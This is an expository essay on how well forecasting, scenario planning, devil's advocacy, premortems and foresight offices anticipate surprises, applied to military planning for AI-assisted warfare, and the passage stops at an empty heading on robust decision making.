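Forecasters did better in later tournaments. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a contest with about 500 questions, most of which were resolved within a year. The team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers won. It found that the top 2% of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, mostly stayed good from one year to the next, which luck alone would not explain. A summary of a 2015 talk by Tetlock at the Long Now Foundation lists several things that helped, including using diverse teams, giving the best individuals extra weight, and moving the average forecast closer to 0% or 100%. If everyone says 66%, the right answer is probably higher, because each person has been cautious after seeing only part of the evidence.

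### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The only long-range forecasts that Tetlock could test came from a side project. He asked only 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. He also asked the 1997 group about 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last forecast period ended in 2022. Both groups spent about a minute on each country.

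Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how well these forecasters distinguished events that happened from those that did not. The score is the chance that the forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
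|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups (approximate) | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists forecast nuclear proliferation well, and were only slightly less accurate over longer horizons. They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that did acquire nuclear weapons, 25-year probabilities of 71% to 75%, while generalists gave 51% to 54%. Specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for generalists. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, where errors grew with the horizon two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation.

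The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributed the contrast to how regular the causes are. A country that wants a nuclear bomb must take much the same steps as earlier countries did, and specialists know those steps, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Military AI seems more like border changes in this respect, because software can change in a week and no one has to build anything as conspicuous as a uranium enrichment plant.

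Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. They deliberately chose slow-moving subjects and attributed whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The finding on proliferation also rests on only three countries.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat. Specialists put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, and generalists at 13% and 18%. No such use occurred, so the specialists scored better, but this is very weak evidence that they understood the risk better. Their forecasts implied an 89% chance of 25 years without nuclear use, compared with 82% for the generalists, so the outcome favours the specialists by a ratio of only about 1.09 to 1. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues say that the best forecasters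 will lose their top ranking after a shock whenever experts had taken the danger less seriously than other people did.

The specialists' forecasts for a decade and for a century were at least more consistent with each other than the generalists' were. A 5% risk per decade, if it stays constant, compounds to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40% over a century, which is what the specialists gave on average. The generalists' 13% per decade would compound to 75%, but they gave 42%.

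### Estimates of nuclear and AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has asked larger groups about disasters that have never happened. Its 2022 tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run. The institute's fuller report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), gives these median estimates for the period to 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

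| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2% | 12% |
| Human extinction through nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Human extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups' estimates differ by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and about eight for extinction through AI. Karger and colleagues found that neither group changed the other's estimates much, despite four months of debate and rewards for persuading each other. In a more intensive study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute put 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics through eight weeks of reading and discussion. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. In another of the institute's studies, on nuclear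 risk alone, the median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

Nobody can score these forecasts for decades, but some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. In 2025 the institute found no clear difference in overall accuracy between the two groups. Both had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance, and specialists about 9%, to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, though someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it will kill people. A defence ministry that consults such surveys for the probability of an AI disaster will find several incompatible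 numbers, and the surveys give it no good way to choose among them.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Machines have more or less caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, open to people and bots. An AI won it for the first time in the summer of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In October, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems had taken the top two places. Humans had taken both places in the spring. But Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that a single Cup involves a good deal of luck, since it has only about fifty questions.

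A separate Metaculus comparison tests the ten best bots, as a team, against ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He took that back in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company.

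The results of ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI models with superforecasters, are still disputed. In July its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, declared that AI had probably reached parity, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI had not matched superforecasters in its own client work, though it admitted that its sample was small. It also cited professional forecasters' large lead over AI on Metaculus, but that lead had almost gone by the spring, according to Wilson's figures.

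ForecastBench gives forecasters the current prediction-market price for some of its questions. Dominus, a pseudonymous writer, calculated in *The Copier Line* (2026) that none of the 527 forecasters, human or machine, that ForecastBench had tested by August had demonstrably beaten that price. Those results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would forecast without a market price to copy. A general staff trying to forecast a failure in its own secret software would have no such price.

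### Questions that nobody has asked

All of these contests begin after someone has written the questions. A typical question from the spring asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Such a question needs a date, a threshold and an agreed source for the answer, so its author must already have the event in mind. In the 25-year study, the researchers chose which countries to ask about, and Tetlock and colleagues observe that picking questions of middling difficulty means the question writers must forecast too. A good forecaster in 2021 might have given a sensible probability that small drones would soon destroy most of the equipment lost in a large war, but someone would first have had to think of the question.

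Skill at short-term questions also comes partly from feedback. A person or a bot that answers hundreds of questions a year can find out that its 70% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, and adjust. Forecasters can't do this for the first war between two AI-assisted commands, because there will be no earlier wars of that kind to check their forecasts against.

The usual scoring rule, the Brier score, does little to reward care about rare events. It is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1%. A forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible can expect 0.01. That gap is too small to detect in a tournament of ordinary length, but the difference between a 1% chance and no chance would matter to a general. Tetlock and colleagues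 recommend logarithmic scoring for such events, which gives a very bad score to a near-zero forecast if the event happens. That would make forecasters more careful about the dangers they are asked about, but it would not add missing dangers to the list.

AI could help list the ways a system might fail. A bot can propose thousands, put a probability on each, and revise them every night, which no human staff could do. The Metaculus and ForecastBench results don't show whether the important failures would be among them, because those contests score only answers to set questions. For now, forecasters are more useful once a staff has named a danger, such as its missile-defence software mistaking a rival's exercise for an attack. They can then say whether the danger is growing and which of several such dangers should get money first.

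## Experiments on scenario planning, red-teaming and structured doubt

Armies, companies and intelligence agencies use methods such as scenario planning and devil's advocacy to find dangers that forecasters could then judge, or to weaken a staff's attachment to its plan. They have taught some of these methods for decades with little evidence that they work. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that hardly anyone had systematically evaluated the ones American intelligence analysts learn. Psychologists and management researchers have run some experiments, but most were small or used students.

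### Scenario planning

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran and studied one-day scenario-planning workshops for American transport agencies. Each expert read one of three or four scenarios for freight traffic over the next 30 years, then met others with the same scenario to work out what the region would need. The experts divided 100 points among proposed roads, rail lines and ports, and vetoed any that would be wasteful in that future. All the groups then compared their votes. An investment counted as robust if it was useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none. A navy could follow the same steps to choose between a second type of sensor and better software for the sensor it already has.

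Researchers disagree about whether scenarios make people less sure of themselves. In a 1993 paper, Schoemaker had MBA students estimate quantities such as a company's market share, with a range around each estimate. The ranges widened after the students had worked with scenarios, which is usually an improvement because people tend to make such ranges too narrow. But the study had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges simply because they were thinking about the question again. In a 1996 study by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek that did have a control group, psychology undergraduates who read scenarios became more confident in their long-range forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate.

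Scenarios may help with another bias, framing, where people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that scenario planning reduced this bias in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Students who used it also rated their own decisions higher than students who used traditional planning tools rated theirs, but the experiment's only evidence of better decisions was these self-ratings.

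In the transport workshops, experts at a state transport department and a seaport judged real investments. Most of their judgments changed during the day, but their average confidence did not. At the port it was 81.1% before and 81.4% after. The scenario that experts had read affected how their judgments changed. Among changed judgments about investments that the expert's group thought useful in its scenario, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. Phadnis and colleagues had assigned the scenarios at random, so a different assignment would have pushed the same people in a different direction. A staff that works through a single vivid scenario may therefore just come to believe in it. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37% of their judgments, compared with 71% overall.

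At a third workshop, 27 experts chose how firmly a federal agency should commit its money. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option, paying for specific projects, fell from 65% to 50% after the experts saw all the scenarios. Support for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. This is the most encouraging result for planning under deep uncertainty, since a flexible plan can survive a wrong forecast. But again there was no control group, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The result is also less certain than it looks because the statistical test treated 351 answers from 27 people as independent.

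### When imagined futures seem too likely

Imagining many futures can make all of them seem more probable than they are. In an experiment described in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists thought through ways Canada might break up and possible futures for Japan's economy. According to economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

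For example, suppose an officer gives a naval crisis a 70% chance of ending peacefully and a 30% chance of ending in shooting. A colleague then asks her to consider four ways shooting could start: software mistakes a ferry for a warship, a drone strays over a border, a false missile warning arrives, or the other side attacks deliberately. Each sounds plausible, and she gives each a 15% chance. These add up to 60%, twice her original figure, and with the 70% for a peaceful ending her total is 130%. If she divides everything by 1.3 to get back to 100%, the chance of shooting is 46%, even though she has learned nothing new about the crisis. If her colleague had asked about four peaceful endings instead, her figure for shooting would probably have fallen.

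The exercise also made the experts' forecasts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for things that did not happen. It had the worst effect on specialists who combined many ideas, the type of thinker who forecast best in the rest of Tetlock's study. Those who explained everything with one big idea correctly dismissed the stranger scenarios. The total of 158% is a mistake whatever happens to Canada, but the loss of accuracy is weaker evidence because it rests on two countries, and the same experts' forecasts would have looked accurate if Canada had broken up.

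Inflated probabilities do little harm if a staff only wants a list of things that could go wrong. They matter more when the staff ranks the list, because the failures described in most detail will tend to get the funding.

People can learn to imagine more futures without making this mistake. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training, or no training. The scenario training encouraged people to generate new futures but warned them against giving probabilities that total more than 100% and against predicting too much change. Over the next year, on 85 questions about real political events, forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with none. The published test statistics imply a small difference,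 about a fifth of a standard deviation. Forecasters with probability training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, did slightly better than those with scenario training, and the team dropped scenario training the following year. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the tournament for four years and found that less than an hour of training in probability judgment improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over a control group.

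### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate argues against a plan without necessarily believing that it is wrong. Usually, one person or team lists the plan's assumptions, attacks them, and presents the critique to the planners, who then defend or revise the plan. In a related method called dialectical inquiry, the critics also propose a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on both methods, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice, while dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage over it. Coulthart reviewed research on methods for intelligence analysts in a doctoral dissertation and also rated the evidence for devil's advocacy as moderate to strong.

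The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks that critics have to mean what they say. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments in which people in groups of four communicated only by computer. In the first, they discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. Everyone favoured a low sum, but the messages they read from the others were scripted, and in some groups one member seemed to argue for a high sum. Some participants thought this was the member's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. Although the arguments were identical, participants who thought the dissent was sincere then considered both sides of the issue, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original view.

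In the second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups discussed a management problem. This time some groups knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view, but it made no difference. Only people who faced an unprompted dissenter came up with more and better solutions.

The studies Schwenk reviewed measured the quality of decisions, whereas Nemeth recorded people's thoughts and the solutions they proposed, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Nemeth's scripts also kept the arguments the same in every condition, so the experiments could not detect whether an assigned critic raises objections that the planners had missed, which may be the main benefit of having one. Generals can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, but they can find an officer who already distrusts the new targeting software and make sure that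 officer gets to speak before the staff settles on a plan.

A language model is an extreme kind of devil's advocate, because everybody knows that it objects on instruction, but it may still raise useful objections. In a 2024 experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang, Ming Yin and colleagues gave groups a recommendation from an AI adviser, along with a language model that argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority view. They found some evidence that groups relied on the adviser more appropriately when the model argued against the recommendation. A targeting staff would need this kind of help to resist automation bias, but would be working faster than the people in the experiment and with much more at stake.

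### The premortem

The premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, is a way of getting everyone on a team to criticise its plan. The leader announces that the plan has already failed badly, so nobody has to be the one who predicts failure. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, the team reads them out in turn, and the planners then look for ways to strengthen the plan.

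Collins's *The premortem* summarises the best-known experiment, which Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins published in 2010. They had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five approaches. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its disadvantages alone or listing both its advantages and disadvantages. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the solutions were good enough to justify that recovery.

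Klein has also made the stronger claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He attributes this finding to experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, but they measured how much people wrote and what kinds of reasons they gave, not whether the reasons were correct.

EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. It concluded that the method had greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks. Experienced teams working on real plans are better subjects than students, but nobody had randomly chosen which projects used the method.

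### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports what they already think. An analyst lists all the possible explanations and all the relevant evidence, marks in a table whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and removes evidence that fits all of them about equally well. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if others have more evidence in their favour. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few assumptions and lists future signs that would show it to be wrong. American and British government handbooks recommend the method.

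The analysis of competing hypotheses did not help analysts in the best test so far. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to half a day of training in the method or to no training. The analysts then had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. The right answer was the Conda tribe, which had a probability of 46% by Bayes' theorem. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose it, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who answered. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

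The training changed how the analysts worked. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts considered how well each piece of evidence distinguished between the tribes, compared with 8 of the 25 untrained analysts, and 15 checked how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one. But just five followed the central rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation. Nine trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. Dhami and colleagues found no such mismatch among the untrained analysts whose work they could check.

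Only three of the trained analysts took into account how large each tribe was, compared with 13 of the untrained ones. This omission is especially serious for rare events, as the numbers in the experiment show. Bayes' theorem multiplies each tribe's share of the population by how well the evidence fits it, so dividing the final probability by the share gives the fit, up to a constant. The Conda made up 30% of the population and had a final probability of 46%, which gives about 1.5. The Acanda made up 5% and had a final probability of 8%, which gives about 1.6. The evidence fitted the two tribes about equally well, although the man was almost six times more likely to be a Conda. An analyst who ignores base rates in the same way when a radar shows something odd could consider a surprise attack as likely as a flock of birds.

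The experiment was too small to show that the method is useless. With about 25 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 24 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of 29. The analysts were also inexperienced, averaging 14 months on the job. Dhami and colleagues argue that the method should have done better on their tidy puzzle than on real intelligence, where evidence is missing or deceptive. That is plausible, but the puzzle supplied all four possible explanations, so it could not test whether the method helps analysts think of explanations they would have missed, which is part of its purpose.

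Coulthart's earlier review was more favourable. It rated the evidence for the method as moderate to strong, but also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. Most of the British analysts seem to have agreed, since they counted evidence on both sides whether or not they had learned the method.

Statistical corrections worked much better on the same analysts. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) studied the probabilities they gave after the task. Like Tetlock's experts, both groups gave probabilities that depended on how finely a question divided the possibilities. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%, and an agency could do the same without training anybody.

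### Stating probabilities as numbers

Intelligence officers have long argued about whether to put numbers on their judgments, since a figure such as 60% may seem more scientific than it is. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this worry in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support a risky action and more willing to gather further information than those who read vaguer assessments. This suggests that a commander who reads "a 60% chance that this is a launcher" will pause more readily than one who reads "probably a launcher". The pause could prevent a strike on what turns out to be a lorry, but it could be fatal if the object is a launcher about to fire.

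Friedman and colleagues found that the professionals became more overconfident when they had to state their own estimates as figures, especially those who were worst at estimating. So it matters who supplies the number. A decision-support system can attach a figure to every target it proposes, and an officer may trust that figure more than the tests behind it justify. The surveys did not cover that situation.

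Overconfidence of this kind may be easy to reduce. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied how 1,894 national security officials judged uncertainty and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The sample is far larger than most in this research and comes from the relevant population.

### Whether these methods reduce surprises

Most of these experiments recorded how confident people felt, how many ideas they had, or whether they solved a problem to which the researchers knew the answer, and none counted surprises. The forecasting tournament came closest because its questions concerned real events that nobody could look up, but the organisers had chosen those events and so had already thought of them. Phadnis and colleagues explain that researchers rarely judge scenario planning by results because so many other things affect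 how a decision turns out that nobody can tell how much the method contributed.

Measuring a staff's confidence is a poor substitute for measuring how often events surprise it. A staff can become less confident without learning anything, and a premortem does harm if it makes officers doubt a sound plan. The number of ideas the staff produces is a better measure, because it can't prepare for a type of failure it has never considered. But experimenters who count ideas seldom check whether any of them later came true.

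A military could run a more direct test in its own exercises. Organisers would hide faults in the software, such as a classifier that fails in fog, and randomly assign some staffs to hold a premortem while others planned as usual. Before the exercise, each staff would write a short list of the failures it expected, and the organisers would count how many hidden faults it included. *Improving Planning*, a 2017 master's thesis at Michigan Technological University, is a partial precedent. It had teams drawn from 52 Army cadets plan and carry out six short field exercises, half of them with a premortem and half with a standard military method of evaluating plans.

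The test would need to be large. Suppose staffs normally anticipate 20% of the hidden faults and a premortem raises this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 300 faults in each group, such as 30 staffs facing ten faults each, and more if some staffs are much better than others. An army that already runs many exercises could manage this over a few years. But the organisers could hide only faults they had thought of, so the test would show only whether a method helps a staff find types of failure that someone already knows about.

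## Foresight offices, and planning that does not rest on a forecast

The experiments on scenario planning and premortems mostly followed people for a day or less. Foresight offices work more slowly, to change what an institution buys, trains for and forbids. Several are decades old, so they have a record to examine. To credit an office with a decision, an outsider would want evidence that it wrote down its advice before the decision, that the advice reached the people who decided, and that they would probably have chosen differently without it. The last condition is the hardest to check, because there is rarely a closely matched institution without a foresight office to compare against.

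### The US Coast Guard's Project Evergreen

In 1998 the leaders of the US Coast Guard worried that their service was good at reacting and bad at long-term planning. They hired a consulting firm to help write five scenarios of the world in 2020. This exercise, called Long View, grew into Project Evergreen, which the service has repeated about every four years since 2003. As in the American transport agencies' workshops, each group of participants starts from one scenario and then looks for strategies that would work in all of the scenarios.

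Its best-known product is "maritime domain awareness", the practice of sharing enough information to know what is happening at sea. The U.S. Coast Guard (2013), in its own history of the programme, traces the concept to Long View, two years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The planners adapted a national commission's general idea about information sharing to the sea, and found it useful in a range of futures, especially those with terrorism. After the attacks it became a central principle of the service's work, and the Navy adopted it too. The advice clearly came before the attacks and reached the people in charge. But the attacks would have pushed any coast guard to watch ships more closely, so Long View may only have saved the service some time.

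Uptake of Long View's other strategies was "uneven", according to the same history, mainly because the exercise was not connected to the budget. Evergreen's managers have tried to fix this. One of them, Eric Popiel, told The Business of Government that the programme should identify challenges early and link them to gaps in capability, so that the service can then link those gaps to its budget.

Researchers disagree about how far this has worked. In *Learning from the Future*, a doctoral dissertation, Scoblic (2020) studied Evergreen qualitatively and concluded that it helped the service both to plan for the long term and to act in the present. His later report, *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, adds that the exercises cost little and that even sceptics thought they had value. He thinks officials neglect the future partly because the present is more predictable, and not only because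 of elections and annual budgets, the usual explanations. If so, telling them to care more about the future will not help much, but a method for handling uncertainty might.

RAND's homeland security centre was less impressed, concluding in 2020 that the Coast Guard's strategy and planning generally lacked obvious connections to any systematic foresight (quoted in CNAS, 2022). Both findings could be correct, since an exercise may change how officers think without changing what the service buys. Personnel policy seems to show the same gap. In 2012 an Evergreen workshop found the personnel system too "brittle" for the futures in the scenarios and called for more flexibility. Ten years later, *USCG Project Evergreen V* (Davenport, Ziegler and colleagues, 2022) still recommended more flexible ways to enter, leave and rejoin the service. The report also mentions that active-duty staff change posts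 every one to three years, so knowledge of earlier rounds tends to disappear.

Evergreen has produced little on AI that a planner could act on. In one of its scenarios, described in the Coast Guard's journal Proceedings of the MSSC, AI is everywhere in media and workplaces and contributes to a national mental health crisis that affects the service's own workforce. That harm is at least specific, and not an obvious one for a coast guard to consider. Senior leaders encounter the scenarios in a turn-based strategy game, Paratus Futurum. But the main technology recommendations in 2022 were that nearly everyone should be comfortable with data and that the service should adopt new tools faster. In August 2025 the programme published findings on four areas of risk: space, Antarctica, "gray zone" competition (hostile acts short of war) and the seabed (Shapiro, 2025, *How the Coast Guard is planning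 for the 2040s and beyond*). There seems to be no public evidence that Evergreen led to any decision about AI.

### Novelists and trend reports

In 2019 the French defence ministry's innovation agency announced a "Red Team" of science-fiction writers and illustrators, which PSL, a Paris university, ran until 2023. About ten authors invented conflicts set between 2030 and 2060, with advice from officers and scientists. In one of the first, stateless pirates attack a space elevator in French Guiana. In another, which is closer to present worries about AI-generated media, people live in separate digital realities, and soldiers have to evacuate people who do not perceive the danger around them. An officer planning an evacuation could use that idea without expecting the rest of the story to come true.

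The ministry kept part of the work secret and does not seem to have named any decision on AI that followed from it. The US Marines tried something similar in 2015, working with science-fiction writers and putting the stories online, according to First Branch Forecast's *Foresight in the Federal Government* (2020). The main argument for hiring novelists is that officials left to themselves tend to write about their own institution. The US veterans' department, for example, found that its first scenarios focused on the department itself and left out external trends that affected its work.

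Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The rise of the futurists*, object to policymakers using fictional scenarios to predict what AI and other new technologies will do. Their objection is strongest when a story implies how likely its events are. A good novelist makes events seem to follow naturally from each other, and Tetlock's experts gave inflated probabilities after imagining Canada's break-up in much less vivid detail than a novel would offer. A ministry can avoid most of this problem by using the stories to add to its list of possible failures and asking other people to rank those failures.

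NATO's long-range reports are more sober. *Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040*, published by its research organisation in 2020, named AI as one of eight technologies likely to disrupt military affairs within two decades and discussed how it would combine with data and autonomous systems. In October 2021 the allies' defence ministers adopted an AI strategy with principles such as reliability and human responsibility. The report may have helped officials agree on terms, but the allies would almost certainly have written an AI strategy without it. They had approved a plan for emerging technologies, including AI, in 2019, and the press was already covering AI widely by then.

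### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sometimes an exercise reveals a specific danger, and the institution has trouble acting on it. In the summer of 2002 US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a combined simulation and live exercise that cost about $250 million. The American side, Blue, was meant to show that better sensors, databases and networks would let commanders decide faster than their enemy. General William Kernan, who headed the command, told reporters in July that the exercise was "the key to military transformation". Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the forces of an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf.

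Van Riper expected Blue to strike first, so he attacked before it could. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger instead of radio, which left Blue little radio traffic to intercept. He then launched cruise missiles together with swarms of small boats, and in the simulation sank 16 American warships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers restored the ships and carried on. Van Riper later said that officials had forbidden him to shoot down approaching aircraft and had ordered him to reveal where some of his units were. He stopped giving orders to his side partway through the exercise.

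Restoring the fleet was defensible. Peter Pace, then the second most senior US officer, pointed out that otherwise thousands of people would have sat idle for the remaining 13 days. Ships in the simulation may also have been easier to surprise than real ones. The later restrictions on Red are harder to defend. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* points out that Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its own review that it had restricted Red's free play so that Blue would win, which meant the exercise was no evidence that Blue's methods worked.

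The danger Van Riper found applies to AI-assisted targeting too. An enemy who learns which signals the software depends on can stop sending them, and the software will then show no threat. This failure is narrow enough to act on, and a navy could check for it by having an opposing team go silent in every trial. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), Van Riper's August report, says that he hid plans from the ambassador playing Red's government because he suspected the ambassador was hiding intentions from him, and that he learned at the end he was right. Software that models an enemy as a single decision-maker would have missed this concealment within Red, however good its data on Red's weapons.

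### The closures of 2025

Foresight offices depend on leaders who are willing to listen to them. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared American military power with that of rivals and looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, ran it until 2015. On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). He restored it that October with less money and lower standing.

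It is hard to say how much the Pentagon would have lost. CNAS (2025) argued for reversing the closure because the office had often contributed important insights by challenging conventional wisdom, and cited its early assessment of China as a military challenge. But many of the office's studies were highly classified, and some went to only one or two readers, according to the political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in The New York Times (2025). The newspaper also notes that the office's high-risk research sometimes produced nothing tangible for the armed forces. A study read by one secretary of defence could matter a great deal, but outsiders have almost no way to trace its effect, and so cannot judge the quality of the office's work on AI.

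The other closure has lasted longer. The Strategic Futures Group, part of the US National Intelligence Council, wrote *Global Trends*, a public report on the coming decades that appeared every four years. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, abolished the group in a reorganisation meant to cut her office (ODNI) to about 1,300 staff, from nearly 2,000 in February. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that, in a letter to staff, she accused the group and another unit of "injecting partisan priorities into intelligence projects". ODNI also dropped the 2025 edition of *Global Trends*, which the group had drafted, saying that it broke professional standards to promote a political agenda. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials said it was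 dropped because its warnings about climate change got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels. Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without the draft. ODNI lists the elimination of "politicized offices" among its achievements, and the group does not appear to have returned.

Scoblic judges that *Global Trends* had little direct effect on policy even before it ended. The 2008 edition warned that a new and highly contagious respiratory disease could cause a pandemic, and that it might well emerge in China or South-East Asia. The warning correctly described the type of event eleven years early, but the United States was still short of masks in 2020. A similar warning about military AI might have as little effect, particularly if it annoyed the people who had to act on it. Scoblic concludes that an office's influence depends far more on the president's support than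 on its place in the government, so designing a better office may do little to protect foresight.

### Danzig's advice to plan for being wrong

If forecasts are often wrong and leaders ignore many of the good ones, a military might do better to depend on them less. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, makes this case to the Pentagon in *Driving in the Dark* (2011). He thinks the Pentagon should keep predicting and suggests ways to do it better, but he objects that it chooses major weapons as though its predictions of future threats will hold, although a weapon may take fifteen years to develop and serve for another thirty.

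He recommends deciding faster where speed helps and putting off decisions that can wait. Factories should be able to change what they make quickly. The Pentagon should favour equipment that can do many jobs, build more of it for short-term use, and maintain several competing designs. The B-52 bomber shows why adaptability matters. The US Air Force bought it in the 1950s to drop nuclear bombs from high altitude, then used it for conventional bombing in Vietnam and later to launch cruise missiles, because the aircraft had room for weapons that nobody had imagined when it was designed. Ukraine's drone makers have done much of what he recommends under pressure.

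Software seems to suit this approach because engineers can replace a model in days, although operators then have little time to learn each version's faults. If every ship in a fleet runs the same model, a trick that works against one ship will work against them all. Competing designs reduce this risk, since two models from different suppliers are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. A navy could also keep its previous model installed so that a captain can switch back to it within minutes.

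A country can do all of this without a rival's consent, which it would need for an agreement to share information. It still has to make some predictions, because equipment can adapt to only some kinds of change. Spare room in a bomber helps if future weapons are bulky, but not if the enemy learns to shoot down every large aircraft.

### Robust decision making

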